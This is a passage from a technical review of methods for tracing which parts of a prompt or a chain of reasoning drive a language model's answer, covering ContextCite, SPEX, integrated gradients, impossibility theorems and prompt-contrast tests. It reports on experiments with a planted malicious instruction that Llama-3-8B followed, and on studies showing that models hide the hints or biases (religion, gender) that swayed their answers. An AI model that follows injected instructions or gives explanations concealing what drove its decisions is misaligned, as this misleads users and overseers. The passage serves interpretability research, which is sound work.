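Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering. With 32 trials, it matched or beat leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradient sizes and text similarity. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports linear datamodeling scores between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite and between 0.75 and 0.94 for AttriBoT, across three open models and three datasets. Trinh and colleagues point out that this measure favours ContextCite, because it tests predictions about random removals and ContextCite fits its formula to random removals.

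ContextCite does well when the cause is a single passage. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a malicious instruction in the context and kept the 91 cases in which Llama-3-8B followed it. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in 90 of them. In another experiment, on the smaller model Phi-3-mini, one apparent error turned out to be correct. The model had refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused when the planted text was absent.

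Repeated information is harder to trace. If ten sentences state the same fact, only one random trial in 1,024 removes them all, so the answer will almost certainly not change in any of 32 trials. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipate that a linear formula may fail here and suggest checking it on a few extra random removals, but with ten copies those would almost always miss the effect too.

The surrogate describes only one prompt and one response, so each new answer also needs its own trials, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out.

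### How often do documents repeat themselves?

Repetition is common. Documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, according to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026). In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) counted copies of facts in two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, the document also stated a required fact in full somewhere outside the official answer location. For financial reports, it was 14 of 26 questions. The AI model Claude annotated the copies, and two people who rechecked a sample found that it had missed some, so the true rate is probably higher.

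Yuan and colleagues then took questions that had such copies and that a model had answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of them correctly when only the official location was masked, but 53% when every known copy was masked. Masking every copy instead of only the official location lowered the accuracy of the three smaller models they tested by 46 to 56 percentage points. Each figure is based on only 25 to 32 questions, but the gaps are large. Someone who masked only the official location would have wrongly concluded that many of these answers did not depend on the document.

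Masking every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model used. In the two-document example, the four probabilities would be the same whether the model always used A when both were available, always used B or combined them.

### Detecting combinations

Two documents can also work together. Their interaction is

v(both) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither),

which is zero when their effects simply add up. The table compares the original example with three others in which the full prompt also gives the right answer with probability 0.9.

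| | Only A | Only B | Neither | Leave-one-out score of A | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| The answer needs both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The model already knows the answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sentence can have a Shapley value or surrogate weight of 0.4 in three different situations. Measuring how the sentences interact distinguishes them, but 100 sentences form 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible.

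In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid the full search by assuming that only a few combinations matter. They write the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each combination of units. To choose which units to mask in each run, they use an error-correcting code, a tool engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each run mixes many terms, and the code lets the algorithm recover the largest ones. SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, but even 100 units take roughly 20,000 runs.

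The paper's running example is a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress." Here "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it. Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, while SPEX credits the pair.

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model chose the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX attributed it to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues take the SPEX result as a sign that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but masking words in the prompt can't show what the model learned in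 training.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of runs to about a tenth. It relies on the finding that when a large combination matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, over 80% of the combinations made by removing one unit from an important combination were also listed as important. Boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones, are good at finding this kind of structure. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the results of random maskings and extracts the interactions from them. Across four datasets, it reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear formula did. The linear formula stopped improving as the number of runs grew, which suggests that it was missing real interactions.

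### Fewer runs, with a guarantee

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates leave-one-out scores in a number of runs that does not grow with the length of the prompt. The algorithm assumes that the combined effects of many units are small.

The algorithm gives each unit a deletion weight wᵢ, from 0 for fully present to 1 for deleted. Near the full prompt, the output measure is

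f(w) = f(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Deleting only unit i sets wᵢ to 1 and the other weights to 0, which leaves f(0) + aᵢ + bᵢᵢ + …. One gradient calculation gives all the slopes aᵢ. For the later terms, the algorithm moves all the weights at once in a random direction and measures how the gradient changes. Averaging over many random directions cancels out the other units' contributions and gives an estimate for each unit. The algorithm then deletes the units with the noisiest estimates one at a time and measures their effects directly.

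The guarantee depends on a condition called stability. Let ‖Tᵣ‖ be the overall size of the terms that multiply r weights together, that is, the square root of the sum of their squared coefficients. The condition is

‖Tᵣ‖ ≤ α/4ʳ

for some constant α. The algorithm then estimates every leave-one-out score to within εα, with high probability, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

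The constants in the proof are large, however. Getting an error of at most α/16 with 99% confidence takes about 19,500 runs, so for any prompt with fewer units than that, deleting each unit in turn would take fewer runs. Each run also takes more compute than an ordinary one and needs access to the model's gradients, which users of commercial models rarely have.

In practice the algorithm may need far fewer runs, but there is little evidence so far. Liaw and colleagues tested it on one prompt with 12 short passages, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They directly deleted the passage containing the answer and estimated the effects of the other 11 from eight random directions. The higher-order terms shrank, as stability requires, but the team measured only the first four orders and always kept the answer passage in place, so the stability check leaves out the deletion that mattered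 most. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that 12 direct deletions may have been faster. Even a perfect estimate would be 0 for each of two redundant documents.

### What takes the place of a removed passage

These methods remove text in different ways. ContextCite deletes a sentence and joins the text around it, while SPEX puts a mask token in its place. Liaw and colleagues leave the words where they are but block the model's attention to them, so the remaining text keeps its position. Each choice sets a different baseline, so even exact leave-one-out scores can differ between methods.

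Deleting part of a prompt can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The deletion removes a fact about Charlie and adds a false claim about John, and the score combines both effects.

Removal can also produce text unlike the model's normal input. A typical ContextCite trial leaves out half the sentences at random. DistilBERT, the model Kang and colleagues used for film reviews, was trained with mask tokens, but the Llama model they used for question answering was not. A drop in the answer's probability may then come partly from the damage to the text. One control is to remove an unrelated passage of the same length. If removing the passage under study lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and removing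 the unrelated one lowers it to 0.8, only 0.2 of the 0.3 drop is specific to the passage under study.

Leave-one-out removal does the least damage, but it misses redundant passages. Finding them requires removing more text, and how that text is chosen matters. When Yuan and colleagues masked every occurrence of a key string from the fact, at least as many answers failed as when they masked automatically detected copies, but the masking covered three times the area.

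The damage from deleting text probably matters more with smaller units, since words depend on their neighbours more than sentences do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a linear formula predicted the effects of removing sentences better than the effects of removing words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different models respond to the same deletions in yes-or-no questions. Agreement between models was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words.

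### When the model already knows the answer

GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of the questions in the test by Yuan and colleagues correctly when every known copy of the relevant fact was masked. Some of these answers may have come from copies that the annotation missed, or from lucky guesses. The model may also have learned some of the facts in training, and masking the prompt does not remove that knowledge.

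Trinh and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each test question, they built a context of six passages, three from that collection and three from texts outside the fine-tuning data. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, before and after fine-tuning. The rankings from before and after scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3, so the lowest scores were only slightly above chance.

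Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is right if the score is meant to show which passages support the answer. But if it is meant to show what would happen without a passage, it should fall when the model no longer needs that passage. The danger is that a system may treat a low score as a sign of irrelevance and discard a passage that a reader would need to check the answer.

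They also tested whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is weaker evidence against the scores than it looks, because the test included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context. The model needed none of the six passages, so removing one was unlikely to reveal where that passage came from.

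One extra run with the whole context removed can distinguish prior knowledge from redundant documents. In the table above, the probability with neither document is 0.1 if either document is enough and 0.9 if the model learned the answer in training. A high probability in this run shows that the model could have answered without the documents, but it may still have taken the answer from them when they were there.

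## Can gradients replace deleting parts of the prompt?

A gradient calculation scores every token of a prompt at once. After the model runs on the full prompt, a backward pass goes back through the layers and computes the slope of the output measure with respect to every number in the input. Together the two passes take about as much computation as three ordinary runs, whereas deleting each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,000 runs. The gradient calculation requires access to the model's weights.

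### Three ways to turn slopes into scores

A language model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers. If eᵢ is the embedding of token i and f is the output measure, such as the log-probability of the answer, then the backward pass computes gᵢ = ∂f/∂eᵢ, which contains one slope for each number in the embedding.

The plain gradient score is the length of gᵢ. It measures how much f changes when the embedding moves very slightly, and it has no sign.

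Gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's embedding by its slope and adds up the results, which gives eᵢ · gᵢ. This is a first-order approximation to the leave-one-out effect, where leaving a token out means setting its embedding to zero. It assumes that the slope stays the same as the embedding shrinks to zero.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which drops the assumption of a constant slope. It takes a baseline e′ for the whole prompt, moves in a straight line from e′ to the real prompt e, and averages the slopes along the way:

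IGᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(e′ + α(e − e′))/∂eᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. Adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change in f, so the scores satisfy

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(e) − f(e′).

This property is called completeness. In practice, a sum over a limited number of points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

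Their example of why the path helps is the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. Suppose that x = 2. The slope there is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and integrated gradients assigns 2 × ½ = 1, which is the true size of the drop. Language models are often on a plateau of this kind. When an answer has a probability of 0.999, a small change in its log-odds changes the probability by only about a thousandth as much.

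### Two inputs are enough to break the match

Completeness makes integrated gradients equal the effect of deletion when there is only one input, but with two or more it fixes only the sum of their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zeros. The table compares it with a function that ignores x₂. Each cell gives the score of x₁, then the score of x₂.

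| Function | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Effect of setting each input to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both gradient methods give the two functions identical scores, yet deleting x₂ changes nothing in one and reduces the other's output to zero. In the first function, x₁ is the smaller number all along the path, so the slope with respect to x₂ is always zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value here "somewhat subjective", but a score of 0 is wrong if the goal is to know what deleting x₂ would do. The same could happen with a prompt when an answer needs two passages and one is much clearer than the other.

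*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) avoids this problem by moving one word at a time to the baseline, for which it recommends a mask token, while keeping every other word unchanged. By completeness, the slopes for that word then add up to exactly the change in output from masking it. But running the model once with the word masked would give the same number, so the gradients save no computation for this purpose.

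Much of the case for integrated gradients is that it satisfies certain axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Claims made in 2017 that it was the only method to do so met with counterexamples from other researchers. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later proved, for several sets of axioms, that it is the only method within a class that satisfies them. As the table shows, a method can satisfy such axioms and still fail to predict the effect of deleting part of the prompt.

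### Between a word and its baseline

Tokens are discrete, so a token can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The gradient at the real prompt describes the effect of a small change to a token's embedding, which produces a vector that belongs to no token. Integrated gradients uses the gradients at many such vectors. The model wasn't trained on them, so its gradients there may reveal little about how it handles text. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an all-zero embedding isn't a valid input either, but they defend it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

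*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Sanyal and Ren tested it on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative, by removing the 20% of words with the highest scores and measuring the fall in the predicted label's probability. For DistilBERT on single sentences, the fall was 0.11 with gradient times input, 0.25 with integrated gradients and 0.31 with the new path. The new path also beat the straight one on all three datasets for both DistilBERT and BERT. It brought no clear gain for RoBERTa, even though its points were closer to real words there too, so distance from real words is probably only part of the problem.

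As with deletion, the choice of baseline matters even when every calculation is exact. In a July 2026 taxonomy of methods that divide an output into a sum of scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference point for the comparison
- the path between the reference point and the input
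- which altered inputs count as nearby
- the rule for passing credit back through the layers.

Their example is f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input ½. From a baseline of (1, 0), x₁ stays at 1, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. Both answers are right. The first splits the effect of adding both inputs between them, and the second is the effect of adding x₂ when x₁ is already there.

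When a prompt asks a question about a document, a baseline that blanks the whole prompt spreads credit over the question, the instructions and the document. Blanking only the document divides up just the difference the document makes, which is usually what the user wants to know.

### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

If a score explains a model, it should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers, whose attribution scores can be shown as a picture called a saliency map. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their maps should differ from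 those of a model trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the maps from both methods still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. When they included the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero from any model when the baseline is also zero. In text, a token with a large embedding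 may similarly get a large score regardless of what the model learned.

Failing the test is not conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. When each image contained two objects and the label depended on only one, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Passing also proves little, because a formula that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass too.

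### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at certain questions about a model. The theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
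- The question is how the output behaves when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the ways under test inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two such behaviours. In the worst case over the possible models, the chance of recognising the first behaviour and the chance of recognising the second add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

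One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. The example uses an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and the range from 1.5 to 2.5. Of the three functions below, the flat one is the earlier saturation example, and the other two follow straight lines between the values shown.

| Function | At 0 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Complete score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
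| Rising | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

By completeness, the score must be f(2) − f(0), which is 1 in every row. You therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a small increase in x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. With several features, the same construction works for each one separately, by linearity.

The theorem applies to both Shapley values and integrated gradients, because both are complete and linear. It does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature, provided that the changes are small enough.

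Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case. They show that for functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the slope at x = 1 at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks, none of them language models, on five sets of tabular data and three of images. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

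*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different theorem, about ranking correlated features. Two equally good models may rely on different features from a correlated pair. A single ranking for both models must then either be wrong about one model or leave the pair unranked.

Neither theorem prevents a researcher from finding out what one particular deletion does. In the table above, a score of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving x from 2 to the baseline in all three rows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Finding out what happens when one sentence is missing takes one run, but a broad question can take many more. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to any small change in ten watermark pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs.

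### Checking the scores by ablation

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested gradient scores on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They randomly set token embeddings to zero, choosing high-scoring tokens more often, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They also adjusted the scores so that every method removed the same number of tokens on average.

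One test removes the tokens that a method scores highest. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all beat random scores in this test on one model, with results of 0.86 to 0.88 against 0.78. On the other model, they got 0.49 to 0.50 and random scores got 0.50. On short film-review sentences, random scores beat all three methods on both models. The reverse test keeps the high-scoring tokens and removes the rest, and there the gradient methods beat random scores on average for both models.

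So the scores find useful tokens, but removing those tokens does not reliably change the output more than removing random ones. The test may partly explain this, since it has the same problems with unnatural input and repeated information as deleting many passages at once. Huang and Chan also used 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

Given these results, gradients are a sensible way to shortlist tokens, which can then be deleted to measure their effects. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, ran a similar check on edits to a model's internal activations. For each response they ablated the five edits with the largest integrated-gradients scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another.

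For a 1,000-token prompt, a researcher might delete the 20 highest-scoring tokens one at a time, along with 20 chosen at random from the other 980. Deleting the high-scoring tokens shows which of them have little effect on the output. Deleting the random ones can find tokens that matter despite scoring zero, like x₂ in the min example. But if ten of the 980 matter, a random sample of 20 will miss all ten about 81% of the time.

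## Can changing the prompt show why a model behaved as it did?

The methods described so far explain one answer to one prompt. Many questions about a model concern a tendency instead, such as whether it favours some loan applicants or resists shutdown. A controlled prompt contrast tests a hypothesis about what causes the tendency. The researcher picks a cue that might matter, such as a sentence giving the applicant's religion, and writes pairs of prompts that differ only in that cue. They then sample many outputs from each version and compare how often the behaviour occurs:

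effect = P(behaviour | cue) − P(behaviour | no cue).

As with reworded prompts, chance can distort the comparison. If a model rejects 40 of 100 applications with the cue and 25 of 100 without it, the true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 28 percentage points. With 1,000 samples of each version and the same rejection rates, the range narrows to 11 to 19 points.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure. One language model proposes cues and writes both versions of each input, and a statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction. The threshold for significance becomes stricter as the number of cues grows, because when many cues are tested, some will appear to have an effect by chance. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified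 them as members of a minority religion. When the decision flipped, the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

### Controls for the contrast

Adding a cue also changes the length and wording of the prompt, and either could change the answer. *Compared to What?* found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed it almost as often, 14.1% of the time. The 14.9% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

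The paper's main control is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the cue does. Its other controls are a fixed, irrelevant sentence placed before the prompt, and reruns of the unchanged prompt to measure how often the answer varies by chance. With such controls, only 5 of 120 tests from an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical decisions remained significant.

However, the gender swap can have an effect even if it flips only as many answers as paraphrases do. If the swap pushes decisions mostly one way and paraphrases push them at random, only the swap shifts the average decision. The paper therefore also tests direction, and by that test it found a clear gender bias in how a model guessed occupations from biographies.

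If the cue is an instruction, the control should also be an instruction. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a reminder not to see false correlations with an unrelated reminder of about the same length. Only the reminder about false correlations substantially raised internal activity linked to analytical reasoning, so length alone probably doesn't explain the change.

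Any single wording of a cue also changes more than the trait it is meant to signal. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender in several ways, including pronouns, first names and explicit labels. In the hiring task, every significant effect that the models did not mention favoured women, and for Claude Sonnet 4 these effects ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points. Effects in the same direction across several wordings are better evidence that gender matters than a large effect from a single wording.

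### Does the explanation mention the cue?

Comparing prompts can also test a model's explanation of its own answer. The researcher adds a cue that is known to change answers, then checks whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as an expert's suggested answer to hard reasoning questions. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

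Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong option. When a hint drove the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The table shows the results for the five kinds of hint that added text, with the reasoning marked in two ways.

| Hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of models |
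|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement over the professor comes from different standards for acknowledgement. The keyword rule accepts any reasoning that says what the professor believes, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as the result of its own analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the earlier study. More explicit hints and different marking probably explain the difference as much as any change in the model.

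Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some of these answers may have moved by chance. That would matter most for weak hints. The "you chose this before" hint moved about 11% of answers and the stolen-key hint about 54%. If 3% of answers would have moved to the hinted option anyway, they would make up more than a quarter of the cases for the weaker hint but only about 6% for the stronger one. In those cases there was no influence to acknowledge, which could explain part of the weaker hint's low score.

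Explanations that a model writes after answering do worse. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to the prompt saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small models, from a baseline of about 22%. When asked why they chose it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

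Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cue in the reasoning itself. Three open models almost always named Albert Einstein when listing the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For 50 questions of this kind, the researchers inserted a thought about avoiding the expected item, which cut how often it appeared by 56 to 93 percentage points. They then asked the models why the item was missing. The models disclosed the planted reason in 14%, 35% and 71% of responses when it was plausible, and in 1%, 5% and 18% when it was hatred of humans. These rates appear to include responses that listed the item anyway and so had no omission to explain. If so, the true rates are somewhat higher.

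### What an omission means

Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, though they would keep using it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest. They sampled many responses that switched to the hinted answer and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For a professor's hint, the chance was close to 0.9 with 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two other models. Extra responses hardly raised the chance when the hint was a metadata tag or a visual mark.

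Even when there is a 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 responses mentions the hint, any single response may be unlikely to mention it. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would do so 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89% of the time, but someone who read only one response would usually see no mention of it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) offers a better defence of written reasoning. The researchers took reasoning that had led a model to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and pasted increasingly long portions of that reasoning after it. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as the pasted portion grew, and the rise was usually gradual. Much of the hint's influence therefore passed through the text, in small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.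 For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, was 30% less common when the hint was present. A reader could have found the weak steps the hint encouraged, even though the reasoning did not reveal that there was a hint.

An explanation that omits the cue also doesn't show what happened inside the model. As Eftekharizadeh points out, the computation that produces the explanation may not use the cue, or may use it without naming it. More transcripts can't show which of these happened.

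### Asking which input decided the answer

Planted-hint tests need a judge to interpret the model's explanation. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) avoid this in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, a September study of ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They ask the models for claims that can be checked directly. For example, a model names a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, and also states which genres it would have named from each input alone. The researchers then supply each input alone and compare the model's answers with its predictions.

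On the film task, the models' claims implied that the text alone would have produced the same answer as the text and poster together in 48.8% of cases. In fact, the text was enough on its own and the poster was not in only 25.5% of cases. Neither was enough on its own in 38% of cases, while the models' claims implied 14.3%.

The models were worse at predicting the effect of an input they had not yet seen. In the median setting, restoring the missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of film cases, but the median rate at which models predicted a change was at most 9.6% on each of the four tasks. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input.

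The design may explain some of that gap. The two rates come from differently worded prompts, and on the film task a single added or dropped genre counts as a change. The prompt also included a line saying that repeating the answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that line for two models raised their median predicted rate on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%. Even so, the actual rate exceeded the predicted rate in 52 of 64 settings across four alternative wordings.

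### Scoring the steps of written reasoning

A model reads its own reasoning as it writes, so each sentence acts as a prompt for everything after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's effect on the final answer by resampling:

1. Keep the reasoning up to the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Do the same with the sentence included.
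3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If p(a) is the share of answer a with the sentence and q(a) is its share with a different sentence instead, the score is

importance = Σₐ q(a) × ln(q(a)/p(a)).

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers without and with the sentence, which is 0 when the two match. If 90% of answers are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, and all the wrong answers are the same, the score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75.

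In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first headed towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. Sentence 13 contained a plan to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, rose sharply. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses this effect because the model has not yet done the conversion at sentence 13. Across 20 pieces of reasoning on 10 maths problems, sentences containing plans or expressions of doubt scored higher than calculations.

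Resampling takes a lot of computation. The responses averaged 144 sentences, so taking 100 continuations from each sentence means generating about 14,400 per response. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose AttriCoT, which takes less computation and generates no new text. It deletes steps from the prompt or the reasoning, measures the average log-probability per token of every later step, and fits a linear surrogate to the results. The coefficient βⱼₜ estimates how much including step j raises the log-probability of step t.

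By default, AttriCoT deletes each step once, on its own. Without the optional penalty on the coefficients, the formula has exactly as many unknowns as distinct results, so each score is a leave-one-out effect. A step that the model restates later can therefore score near zero. Also deleting some pairs of steps improved the results only slightly.

Wei and colleagues checked the scores by deleting the highest-ranked steps and measuring the fall in log-probability. On school maths problems, the fall was 3% to 19% larger than with the better version of another method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks attention to one sentence at a time. The check resembles what AttriCoT fits, which gives AttriCoT an advantage. The comparison does not include resampling, and it would be hard to interpret if it did, because deletion and resampling measure different things. The table uses invented numbers for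 two sentences from the binary-digits problem.

| Sentence | Probability of the stored answer, before and after deletion | Share of continuations that answer 19, with the sentence and with a different one |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me convert the number to decimal." | 0.99 → 0.98 | 90% → 40% |
| "Its base-2 logarithm is about 18.7." | 0.99 → 0.50 | 99% → 98% |

Deleting the plan has little effect because the conversion it led to is still in the text. If the plan is resampled instead, and the model continues from a different sentence, it may never do the conversion. Deleting the logarithm removes a step just before the answer, but a model that continues from that point will usually calculate it again. Resampling is therefore the better way to find out how the reasoning would have continued without a sentence, since deletion only tests whether the rest of the text still supports its ending.

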